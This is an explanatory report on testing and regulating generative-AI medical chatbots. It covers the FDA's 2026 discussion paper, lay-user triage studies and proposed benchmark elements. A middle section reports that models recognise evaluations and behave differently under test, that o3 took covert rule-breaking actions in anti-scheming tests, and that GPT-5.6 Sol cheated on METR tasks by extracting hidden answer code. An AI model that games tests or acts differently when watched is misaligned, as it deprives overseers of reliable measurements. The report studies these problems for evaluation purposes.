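A company that builds on somebody else's model may not know how the supplier trained it or where it tends to fail. The supplier may be willing to tell the FDA but not its customers, some of whom may also be competitors. The FDA already has a programme in which a supplier files confidential information with the agency and lets device manufacturers refer to it in their own applications. The discussion paper asks whether developers of general-purpose models should use this programme too.

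Hall Render says a "foundation model device master file" might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known limitations and failures, its results on health benchmarks and for different groups of patients, its safeguards, and the supplier's commitments about updates. Participation would be voluntary. The supplier could let FDA reviewers read the file without disclosing it to the public or to each device manufacturer, and many manufacturers could rely on the same file.

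A file would not amount to approval of the model, so each manufacturer would still have to show that its finished device is safe and effective for its intended use. This is sensible because two devices built on the same model can have different instructions, documents and users. The commitments about updates may be the most useful part for keeping the product in use the same as the one tested. A supplier that promised three months' notice and continued access to the old version would give manufacturers time to test the new one. A file that only described the current model would go out of date with the next update. The main weakness is that a supplier with many other customers may see little reason to make such promises for a few medical devices.

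### Members of the public with a chatbot

Even if the product stays the same, people can get worse results with it than testers do. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this difference in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. They collected the data between 21 August and 14 October 2024 and published the study in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark articles.

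Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, revising each until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance on a five-level scale. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3 and one used Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

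Each participant had up to two scenarios. For each one, they had to say which level of care they needed and name the conditions that influenced their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios to the models without a participant, 60 times each. The table shows how the models did alone and how often they mentioned a relevant condition in conversations with participants.

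| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Alone: chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| In conversation: mentions a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used chatbots did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users combined. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, but with 600 responses per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points in either direction.

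Participants who used a chatbot lost accuracy at two points. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants, so some information did not reach the model. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones, since only 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct.

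The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made errors. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Small differences between messages may also have mattered. Two participants described the same dangerous kind of headache, caused by bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces the replies. GPT-4o told one participant that it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark room. It correctly told the other, who had described a sudden headache that was the worst ever, to seek emergency care. Bean attributes the difference to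 the wording. Since each participant sent the message only once, random variation could also explain some of the difference. Testers would have to send both messages many times to find out.

### Why easier tests did not predict the result

The researchers checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions, and compared each model's scores with the participants' results. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

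The study also replaced its human participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the human results. They also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Simulated and human results for each scenario were only weakly related for the level of care and unrelated for the conditions. A tester who relied on simulated patients would therefore have overestimated how well people do and learned little about which scenarios people find difficult.

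The comparison with a control group matters as much as the use of real people. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose judging AI by its utility, which they define as the change in what a person can do because of it:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before using it

The "before" can also be what the same person could do at that time without help. By a similar standard, the chatbots in the 2024 study had roughly zero utility for choosing a level of care and negative utility for naming conditions, even though the models scored high on their own. Test results can also fail to hold in use for narrow classifiers. Mondal and Bhardwaj give the example of a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, which missed 67% of cases in hospitals despite strong results in its maker's own tests.

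### Whether newer models close the gap

The models in the study were old by the time it appeared. In the New York Times article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's current models are significantly better at answering health questions, citing internal data that showed fewer hallucinations and fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. That may well be true, but GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time on its own, so better medical knowledge could have removed only a small part of the loss. Newer models would help more if they asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation, but the study can't show whether they do.

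One of the study's researchers replied in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of advice to patients, cites poor results for ChatGPT Health from a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. In that study, however, the researchers entered written scenarios themselves in January 2026. The results therefore show that a newer product can give poor advice even without a confused user, but they provide little evidence on whether users still get less from a model than it can offer.

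Several other studies are more encouraging, although each differs importantly from the 2024 study. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those without one did so 32.4% of the time. On a case of a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were correct and none of the others were. Medical students probably know which details to give a model and which of its suggestions make sense, so their success fits the idea that communication was the public's main difficulty.

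A more specialised product may also avoid that difficulty. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of a symptom-assessment platform. After using it, patients were less uncertain and used health care more appropriately. This is good evidence for products of this kind, but a chatbot that people can ask about anything may not have the same effect.

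*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. By the rule of three, no stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Patients using the chatbot at home would also not have a physician watching.

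A closer successor to the 2024 study is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a randomised trial that enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025, according to its registry entry. It compared an AI chatbot with an ordinary internet search, and people's decisions after using the chatbot with their first guess. It had nearly five times as many participants as the British study, so it could detect much smaller benefits.

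The older study's participants were also dealing with made-up scenarios, as Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out in the article that CNA reprinted, and newer models would not remove that limitation. Somebody with a real headache can answer a follow-up question that the scenario doesn't cover and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or in pain. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger. The control group worked with the same scenarios, so the artificial setting can't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse at naming conditions.

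### Whether a model recognises the test

A retinal classifier analyses each photograph the same way in a clinical trial as in a clinic. A language model, however, can pick up signs of a test from what it reads, such as a request that looks like an exam question or files from a company that seems invented. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it may change the model's behaviour.

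A test can underestimate how often a model misbehaves in real use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it recognises as tests and in 2% of those it does not. If it recognises 80% of the test conversations, the test will give a rate of 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%. In real use, if it never mistakes a conversation for a test, the rate will be 2%, about four times as high. A larger test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

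In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUROC of 0.83, which means it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models recognised tests more easily when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task than when it showed a chat.

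This experiment measured whether models could recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show how often a model considers, unprompted, that it might be in a test, or whether it acts differently when it does. Some of the tests may also have been easy to recognise because they used familiar exam formats.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common. The training may have made the model more honest, but some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising more of the tests.

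A model's reasoning is not a reliable guide to whether a test distorted its behavior. A model may mention the test and still do what it would have done anyway, so counting such remarks can overstate the number of distorted results. It may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning, so the absence of remarks does not prove that the test was realistic.

Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real conversations, as OpenAI did when it forecast the behaviour of new models from users' chats with older ones. This is more difficult when the model uses tools, because testers must also imitate the websites, files and programs it works with.

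### How cheating undid a measurement

A model can also exploit the way a test is scored. This differs from evaluation awareness because the model might do it without any sign that it has recognised the test. It can also distort a result even more than evaluation awareness does. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

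METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score such attempts.

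| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

For example, suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on ten and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the ten tasks it cheated on are left out. The model therefore falls short of solving half the tasks of this length only if cheating counts as failure.

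Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for finding a fault in the test, which is a skill but not the one METR wanted to measure. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

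METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also believes that a model's instructions and the exact wording of a task can affect how often the model cheats. Two careful testers could therefore get different rates of cheating from the same model and tasks, and a score is hard to interpret unless they publish their instructions and scoring rule with it.

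METR also observed that the model was considerably aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but did not publish how often this happened. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. For the same reason, METR would become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. A model that had stopped cheating and one that had learned to hide it could get the same result in a pre-release test, and METR thinks nobody could tell them apart without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

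## Narrowing the product so that the classifier test still applies

Many of the difficulties in testing a chatbot come from the fact that people can ask it anything and it can reply with anything. A manufacturer can restrict both. For example, a product might only decide whether a patient's message describes an emergency. Testers can collect messages from the kind of patients specified on the label, have doctors decide which ones describe emergencies, and count the product's errors. A trial of reasonable size will include enough emergencies to estimate how often the product misses one. The manufacturer can lock the software, and a clinic can train the people who use it. The five conditions behind the IDx-DR claim then hold about as well as they did for IDx-DR, even if the software contains a language model.

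On this view, the only reason classifier tests seem not to transfer is that companies won't say what their chatbots are for. A regulator can decline to judge a product until the maker names a function that somebody can check, so it doesn't need a new kind of test. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed this option at its November 2024 meeting on generative devices. The minutes, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024), record that Pratik Shah suggested either narrowing a model's scope or replacing the traditional measures with preference tests, in which people choose the best of several answers. Another participant, Thomas Radman, asked whether generative products should have unbounded outputs or a narrower focus. Noah Zimmerman, a speaker from the public hearing, replied that both were feasible, depending on the intended use.

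### What the committee advised

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) reports that committee members, whose advice the FDA does not have to follow, generally agreed that the right measures depend on the intended use. For a diagnostic device, these would generally still include sensitivity and specificity. Members also wanted to know how the device performs in different populations and settings, how repeatable its results are, how often it hallucinates, how severe its errors are, and how it performs in stress tests and unusual cases. They asked for a plan to monitor the device after sale.

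Software that drafts chest X-ray reports, which several companies are developing, shows why a generative device needs the additions. Testers can treat each report as a verdict on pneumonia and calculate the two rates. But those rates don't account for the rest of the report, which might describe a nodule that isn't there, or mention it in only one run out of three.

Testers could calculate sensitivity and specificity for nodules and every other finding too. But if the software looks for 20 findings with a specificity of 98% on each, and its errors are independent, 33% of healthy patients will get at least one false finding (1 − 0.98^20). So the classifier test can cover a fairly broad product one function at a time, but good results for each function don't guarantee a good result for the whole report. The test also covers only the findings on the testers' list.

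### A worked example: messages that signal an emergency

The classifier test is well suited to emergency detection, which regulators care about. At a second meeting of the committee, on mental health devices, an FDA official listed missed crisis identification among the hazards of generative therapy products (*Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025).

Suppose a clinic's chatbot has a component that flags emergencies, and testers draw 10,000 patient messages at random. Three doctors decide by majority vote which messages describe an emergency, without seeing which ones the component flagged.

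| | Doctors: emergency | Doctors: no emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 392 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,408 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

The sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%, and the specificity is 96%. Only 33% of the 582 alarms are correct, but a nurse could check them all. These results support a claim about detection as well as the IDx-DR trial did for retinopathy.

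The two numbers cover only detection. They don't measure what the chatbot writes after it detects an emergency, which could include advice to take somebody else's heart tablets. They don't measure the quality of its other 9,418 replies, or what patients do next. Suppose 98% of the replies to detected emergencies are correct, and 80% of the patients who get a correct reply follow it. If nobody else seeks help, the share of emergencies that end with the patient seeking help is:

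0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.74

The reference standard is also incomplete, because doctors who read a message can judge only what the patient wrote. If a man having a heart attack mentions indigestion but not his tight chest, the doctors and the software may both classify his message as not an emergency, and this will appear in the table as a correct all-clear. Finding out what happened to the patients afterwards would give a better standard but cost more.

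Kintsugi, a company that screens for depression and anxiety from the sound of people's voices, partly avoids this problem. Its chief executive told the 2025 meeting that the company validates its measurements against structured clinical interviews in blinded trials. People can say whatever they like to such a product, but it still produces a screening result that testers can compare with an independent diagnosis.

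A designer can also remove some of the risk that the two rates don't cover. When the component detects an emergency, the product can show a fixed message that doctors have approved instead of one the model writes. That message needs no statistical test because it is always the same.

### UpDoc

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, takes this approach further. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, calling the app the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models (McGuireWoods, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, 2026).

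The FDA's published documents on K253281 describe the conversation without mentioning a language model. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin doses by voice, chat or keypad. A "Conversation Service" talks to them, and the app calculates each dose from settings that a clinician has chosen, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target and the rule for adjusting the dose. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes the same division, with the language model handling the conversation and a fixed algorithm setting the dose. But Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, cautions that the June announcement might refer to a later clearance that the FDA had not yet published.

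UpDoc also follows fixed rules when handling symptoms and doesn't diagnose them. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan covers, the plan determines whether to change the dose or to lock the app and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the app always locks and gives that instruction.

The evidence for UpDoc's clearance was very different from the IDx-DR trial. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, with an existing insulin calculator, d-Nav, as its predicate. The FDA's file lists software and cybersecurity tests and studies of whether people can use the app safely, and states that the company did no clinical testing. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* adds that patients and clinicians took part in the usability studies, but gives no numbers. Innolitics traces the product to a Stanford randomised trial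 of a voice-based insulin assistant, which ended in 2022, but the clearance was not based on that trial.

Asking for less evidence is reasonable when a clinician sets the plan and ordinary code does the arithmetic. The main remaining risk, as Innolitics points out, is that the model passes the wrong facts to that code. Suppose a patient says her blood sugar is 115, which is within a typical target range of 80 to 130, and the app records 150. The rules might then raise her dose. By default they can't change it by more than 20% at a time, so 40 units could become at most 48. Missing a symptom could be worse, because the app would not lock.

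Sensitivity and specificity suit this risk well. Testers could play recordings of patients to the app, have nurses list the symptoms in each one, and count how many of those symptoms the app records and how many others it invents. The FDA's published documents contain no such figures, although the company's confidential software tests may include them. UpDoc therefore shows that a narrow design can satisfy the regulator, but without published figures it doesn't show that the classifier test works on a language model.

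UpDoc also has a predetermined change control plan, which allows new insulin products, languages and ways of entering data, among other changes. The dosing logic must stay deterministic after any change, so the same data always produce the same dose. The plan has no category specifically for switching to a different language model, although a new model could change how well the app understands patients.

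After the June announcement, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device. The FDA's definition may explain the apparent contradiction. It covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, so the agency may not count an app whose doses come from fixed rules.

### Whether instructions can keep a model within its use

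Many products have no such rules, and their makers rely mainly on written instructions to keep the model to its stated use. The model can easily stray from that use. In its briefing for the 2024 meeting, the FDA gave the example of software that summarises a patient's visit to a doctor. If the software hallucinates a diagnosis that nobody raised, it has made a diagnosis, which is outside its stated use.

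In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether instructions could limit a model to decision support. They told 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 that they were decision support tools without FDA authorisation, so they could support a health professional's judgement but must not replace or direct it. In particular, the models must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency. A second version of the instructions added 48 examples from FDA guidance.

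Each model then got three requests: one about preventive care, one about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The researchers used five clinical scenarios and ran each five times. The table shows how often the final reply contained the kind of advice the instructions prohibited.

| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
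|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, either version | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, either version | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern, rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Desperate intern, rules and examples | 68% | 76% |

The instructions worked for routine questions but failed in emergencies, where the researchers had most clearly forbidden specific advice. Adding examples made no overall difference in emergencies. Each percentage comes from only 25 replies, and five replies to the same scenario are not independent, so the differences between the models are uncertain.

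Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept for Llama-3 because they list aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose among its suggestions. Aspirin does not treat an opioid overdose and can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

These models are old, and newer ones probably follow instructions more reliably, so the same percentages may not hold for a product sold today. In the January 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health, a newer product, recommended levels of urgency for written cases, although OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. But OpenAI had not told the product to refuse such requests, so the study doesn't measure whether a newer model would obey a restriction. Manufacturers can measure how often their own products break one. By the rule of three, 300 independent requests without a forbidden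 reply would put the rate below 1% for requests of that kind, with about 95% confidence.

Weissman and colleagues tested only instructions, but companies have stronger ways to narrow a product. They can train a model for one task, or add a filter that blocks messages outside the intended use. Such a filter is itself a classifier, and testers can measure how often it blocks what it should. But they need a sample of the messages it should block, which can be about anything and are much harder for a company to list than the questions its product answers. Testing the filter therefore raises the same problem of sampling open-ended use.

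UpDoc's designers reduce this problem by limiting what can happen after a message gets through. A patient can say anything to the app, but the dose must still come from the clinician's plan. This works for insulin because a short set of rules can cover the decision. A product that explains test results has to write new text for each patient, so its maker can't limit that text in the same way.

### General chatbots sold without a medical claim

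Narrowing also requires a company to accept a medical purpose for its product, and the makers of general chatbots mostly disclaim one. Critics have argued for years that these disclaimers should not matter. In 2023, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues wrote in *Nature Medicine* that large language model chatbots require approval as medical devices. *Dangerous chatbots* (2023), a summary of the paper from Gilbert's university, TU Dresden, states that almost every medical use of these models requires regulatory control in the EU and the US. Part of the argument is that US law exempts some decision support software only if the professional using it can review the basis for its advice, and language models can't explain their answers well enough to qualify.

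The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a 2026 commentary by two students connected with Harvard Law School, applies a similar argument to ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched the product in January 2026 to help users understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records they upload. OpenAI says the product should support medical care, not replace it. The students reply that the FDA can also consider what the company knows about how customers use the product. If OpenAI knows that people will ask about a lingering cough and builds no barrier against such questions, they argue, diagnosis is part of the intended use.

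But this argument applies to almost any general-purpose chatbot, since people ask all of them about coughs. Gilbert and colleagues might welcome that conclusion. The FDA would then be regulating a device intended for nearly every use, and testers would still have no population to sample. Either the company would have to narrow the product, or the FDA would need another kind of assessment.

Those on the other side rely on the company's stated purpose. Chu, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, accept that a tool can fall outside device rules if it clearly offers only information and sends people to professionals for personal advice. At the FDA's 2025 meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that his company's app for stress and relationship problems could remain a low-risk wellness product under existing guidance. He said it repeatedly tells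 users that it cannot diagnose. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research answered that wellness and treatment overlap, because a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

Stated purposes alone are hard to rely on, given what Chu and colleagues found in OpenAI's public store. In September 2024 they identified 1,055 customised health chatbots there. None had approval as a device in the US, the EU or Australia, and 624 used a professional title such as "doctor" or "therapist" in their name or description. The most popular, with over 200,000 conversations, was labelled a therapist and psychologist, but also "non-medical therapy". The researchers mostly read names and descriptions, so they did not establish how many of the chatbots gave harmful advice, and they stress that some may be useful and need no regulation.

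The FDA's current position lies between the two sides. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA wrote that software that gives patients a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation is a device and a focus of its oversight, whether or not the software is generative. It also wrote that developers generally don't intend general-purpose models as devices, and that products for administration or a healthy lifestyle may fall outside the definition of a device. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots and has loosened some limits on which digital tools count as wellness products. The August 2026 discussion paper changes none of this, and the FDA says the paper does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA is accepting comments on the paper until 19 October 2026.

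### What a narrow product can't do

A narrow product is less useful because it has to turn people away. If an UpDoc user mentions a sore throat that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention. That is a cautious choice for insulin, but a false alarm if she only has a cold. In the study by Weissman and colleagues, GPT-4 went against its instructions by recommending naloxone, the antidote to opioids, for an overdose. A bystander could have saved a life with that advice, which a model that followed its instructions would not have given. The researchers therefore call for methods that keep a model to its approved use without losing its flexibility, and suggest that regulators may need a way to authorise general decision support.

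People turned away by a narrow product may ask a general chatbot instead. Suppose 1,000 people each have a question about their medicines, and a general chatbot would answer 5% of the questions badly, giving 50 bad answers. A narrow product has an error rate of only 1%, but it accepts just 300 of the questions. If the other 700 people ask the general chatbot, the total is 3 + 35 = 38 bad answers. A broader medical product that answered all 1,000 questions with an error rate of 2% would give only 20, but assessors would find that rate much harder to establish.

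## Assessing a chatbot as clinicians are assessed

Doctors answer patients' open-ended questions without having been tested on every case they might meet. Licensing bodies rely on training, examinations that sample the field, and supervised practice, and they can review a doctor's fitness later. In a similar competency assessment of a chatbot, assessors would test a set of skills, observe the product in supervised use, and infer that it can also handle cases they did not test. If that inference is sound, a regulator could allow a broad product onto the market without establishing its error rate over all possible conversations.

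### From licensing proposals to the FDA's paper

The FDA took the idea from recent medical literature. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the agency cites Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025), Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026). Freyer and colleagues wrote about AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, while Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing framework. The FDA also says two recent studies, probably the pair from 2026, found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. According to the passage Eglovitch quotes, the studies propose modeling regulation instead on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

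The FDA's scheme is more cautious. The agency would assess chatbots as clinicians are assessed, but without granting the medical licence that normally follows, which covers a person across a wide field and leaves that person to decide which cases to refer. The FDA says that it regulates medical devices and not generative AI as such, and a device authorisation covers one product for one intended use. A chatbot that passed would therefore get permission only for its stated use.

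The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 has 30 pages and 26 questions for the public. The FDA states that the paper neither proposes nor makes policy, and that companies should not treat it as a list of the evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to run such a scheme. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that Congress would almost certainly have to change the law. But Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* quotes Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, as saying that the goal is "formal policy guidance".

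To see how the scheme might work, suppose a company sells a triage chatbot that adults use at home when they feel ill. It asks about their symptoms and recommends one of four actions: call an ambulance, see a doctor today, book an ordinary appointment, or manage at home.

### The risk grid

The FDA would first place the chatbot on a grid with two axes. One axis ranks a function by how independently it acts, from giving information that does not direct the user, to giving information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other ranks the harm that could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

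In the FDA's examples, as reported by Innolitics, a score for someone's cardiovascular risk is non-directive information. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy and advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain are both only information, but the first ranks low and the second ranks high. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The evidence a company needs would depend on the function's place on the grid, whether or not the function uses a language model.

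The triage chatbot takes no action itself, but it tells people what to do, and a wrong answer could kill someone. It therefore belongs near the severe end of the second axis. Adding "talk to your doctor" to every reply would not lower its rank, because the FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction. The agency may rank functions for patients higher than the same functions for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to the existing exemption for decision support software, which also depends on whether the user can check the advice.

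The grid is less useful for deciding what a company has to do next. Covington objects that the FDA does not say how much scrutiny a device in each region of the grid would face, or how the regions correspond to the three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but says that neither companies nor FDA reviewers have a consistent way to place a device on them. One chatbot might say "go to the emergency department now", while another says "these symptoms often mean a serious heart problem". The second sounds less like an instruction, but a frightened reader would probably do the same thing after reading either.

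The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and developers of general-purpose models, also fears that sharp lines on the grid would lead companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and it opposes treating patient-facing products as riskier by default. It thinks the assessment should depend on the path from an output to a clinical decision, including any review by a qualified person. That test is reasonable, but it gives no reason to treat the triage chatbot as less risky, because nobody reviews the chatbot's advice before the patient acts on it.

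### The ten elements of the exam

The company would next test the chatbot at scale without patients, which the FDA calls device benchmarking. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them according to a device's intended use and risk. The first two columns below summarise Innolitics' account of the list, and the third adds a possible test for the triage chatbot.

| Element | What the FDA wants tested | Possible test for the triage chatbot |
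|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | How soon it escalates as a case develops, false reassurance, too little or too much urgency | A man mentions indigestion first and a tight chest two messages later |
| Staying within scope | Adversarial prompts, emotional pressure, drift in long chats, needless refusals | A user begs for a dose of someone else's heart tablets |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information | A headache could be a migraine or a bleed |
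| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | A woman having chemotherapy reports a fever |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, possible causes, settling on one too early | A woman has abdominal pain and may be pregnant |
| Quantities | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | A user gives a temperature of 102 without a unit |
| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, users' excessive trust | The instruction to call an ambulance comes first |
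| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of information, long chats | Two descriptions of one headache get the same advice |
| Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy | A message has many spelling mistakes |
| Agentic skills | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | Needed only if the chatbot can act, for example by booking an appointment |

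Several of these elements address weaknesses of the usual benchmarks. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would fail the first element, and one that refused every question would fail the second. Repeated runs and rewording would expose random variation that a single run would miss. The FDA would test the finished product, with its instructions, safeguards and interface, so good results for the underlying model alone would not be enough.

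No one has yet decided who would write the exam. Companies could write tests for their own devices, but the FDA is also considering published tests that many companies could reuse. Innolitics welcomes a common exam because reviewers could then compare scores across applications. The FDA names contamination, saturation and unrepresentative questions as problems with public benchmarks. The law firm WSGR reports that the agency asks whether qualified third parties could hold secret test sets, run parts of the assessment or supply expert judges.

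### Conditions on automated graders

Scoring ten elements over many conversations would take too long by hand. The FDA wants scoring rubrics based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts. It also wants the judges to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model, even "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". A company whose chatbot runs on an OpenAI model presumably could not use HealthBench's usual grader, which is also an OpenAI model.

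The FDA sentence that Innolitics quotes covers only a grader's independence. Innolitics infers that the grader must also be qualified in the clinical field and validated against human judgements. These extra conditions are sensible, because an independent grader can still be inaccurate.

Innolitics, which sells this kind of work, suggests having people annotate 1,000 reports to train a grader instead of annotating all 10,000. This could save a company a great deal of labour. But because the grader has learnt from those labels, the company would need a second set of human labels to measure the grader's accuracy before it could report a reliable harm rate.

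### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Test results may not hold in real use, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five forms in order of increasing rigour:

1. In retrospective evaluation, the device answers inputs from past patients, and testers may add synthetic cases where data are scarce.
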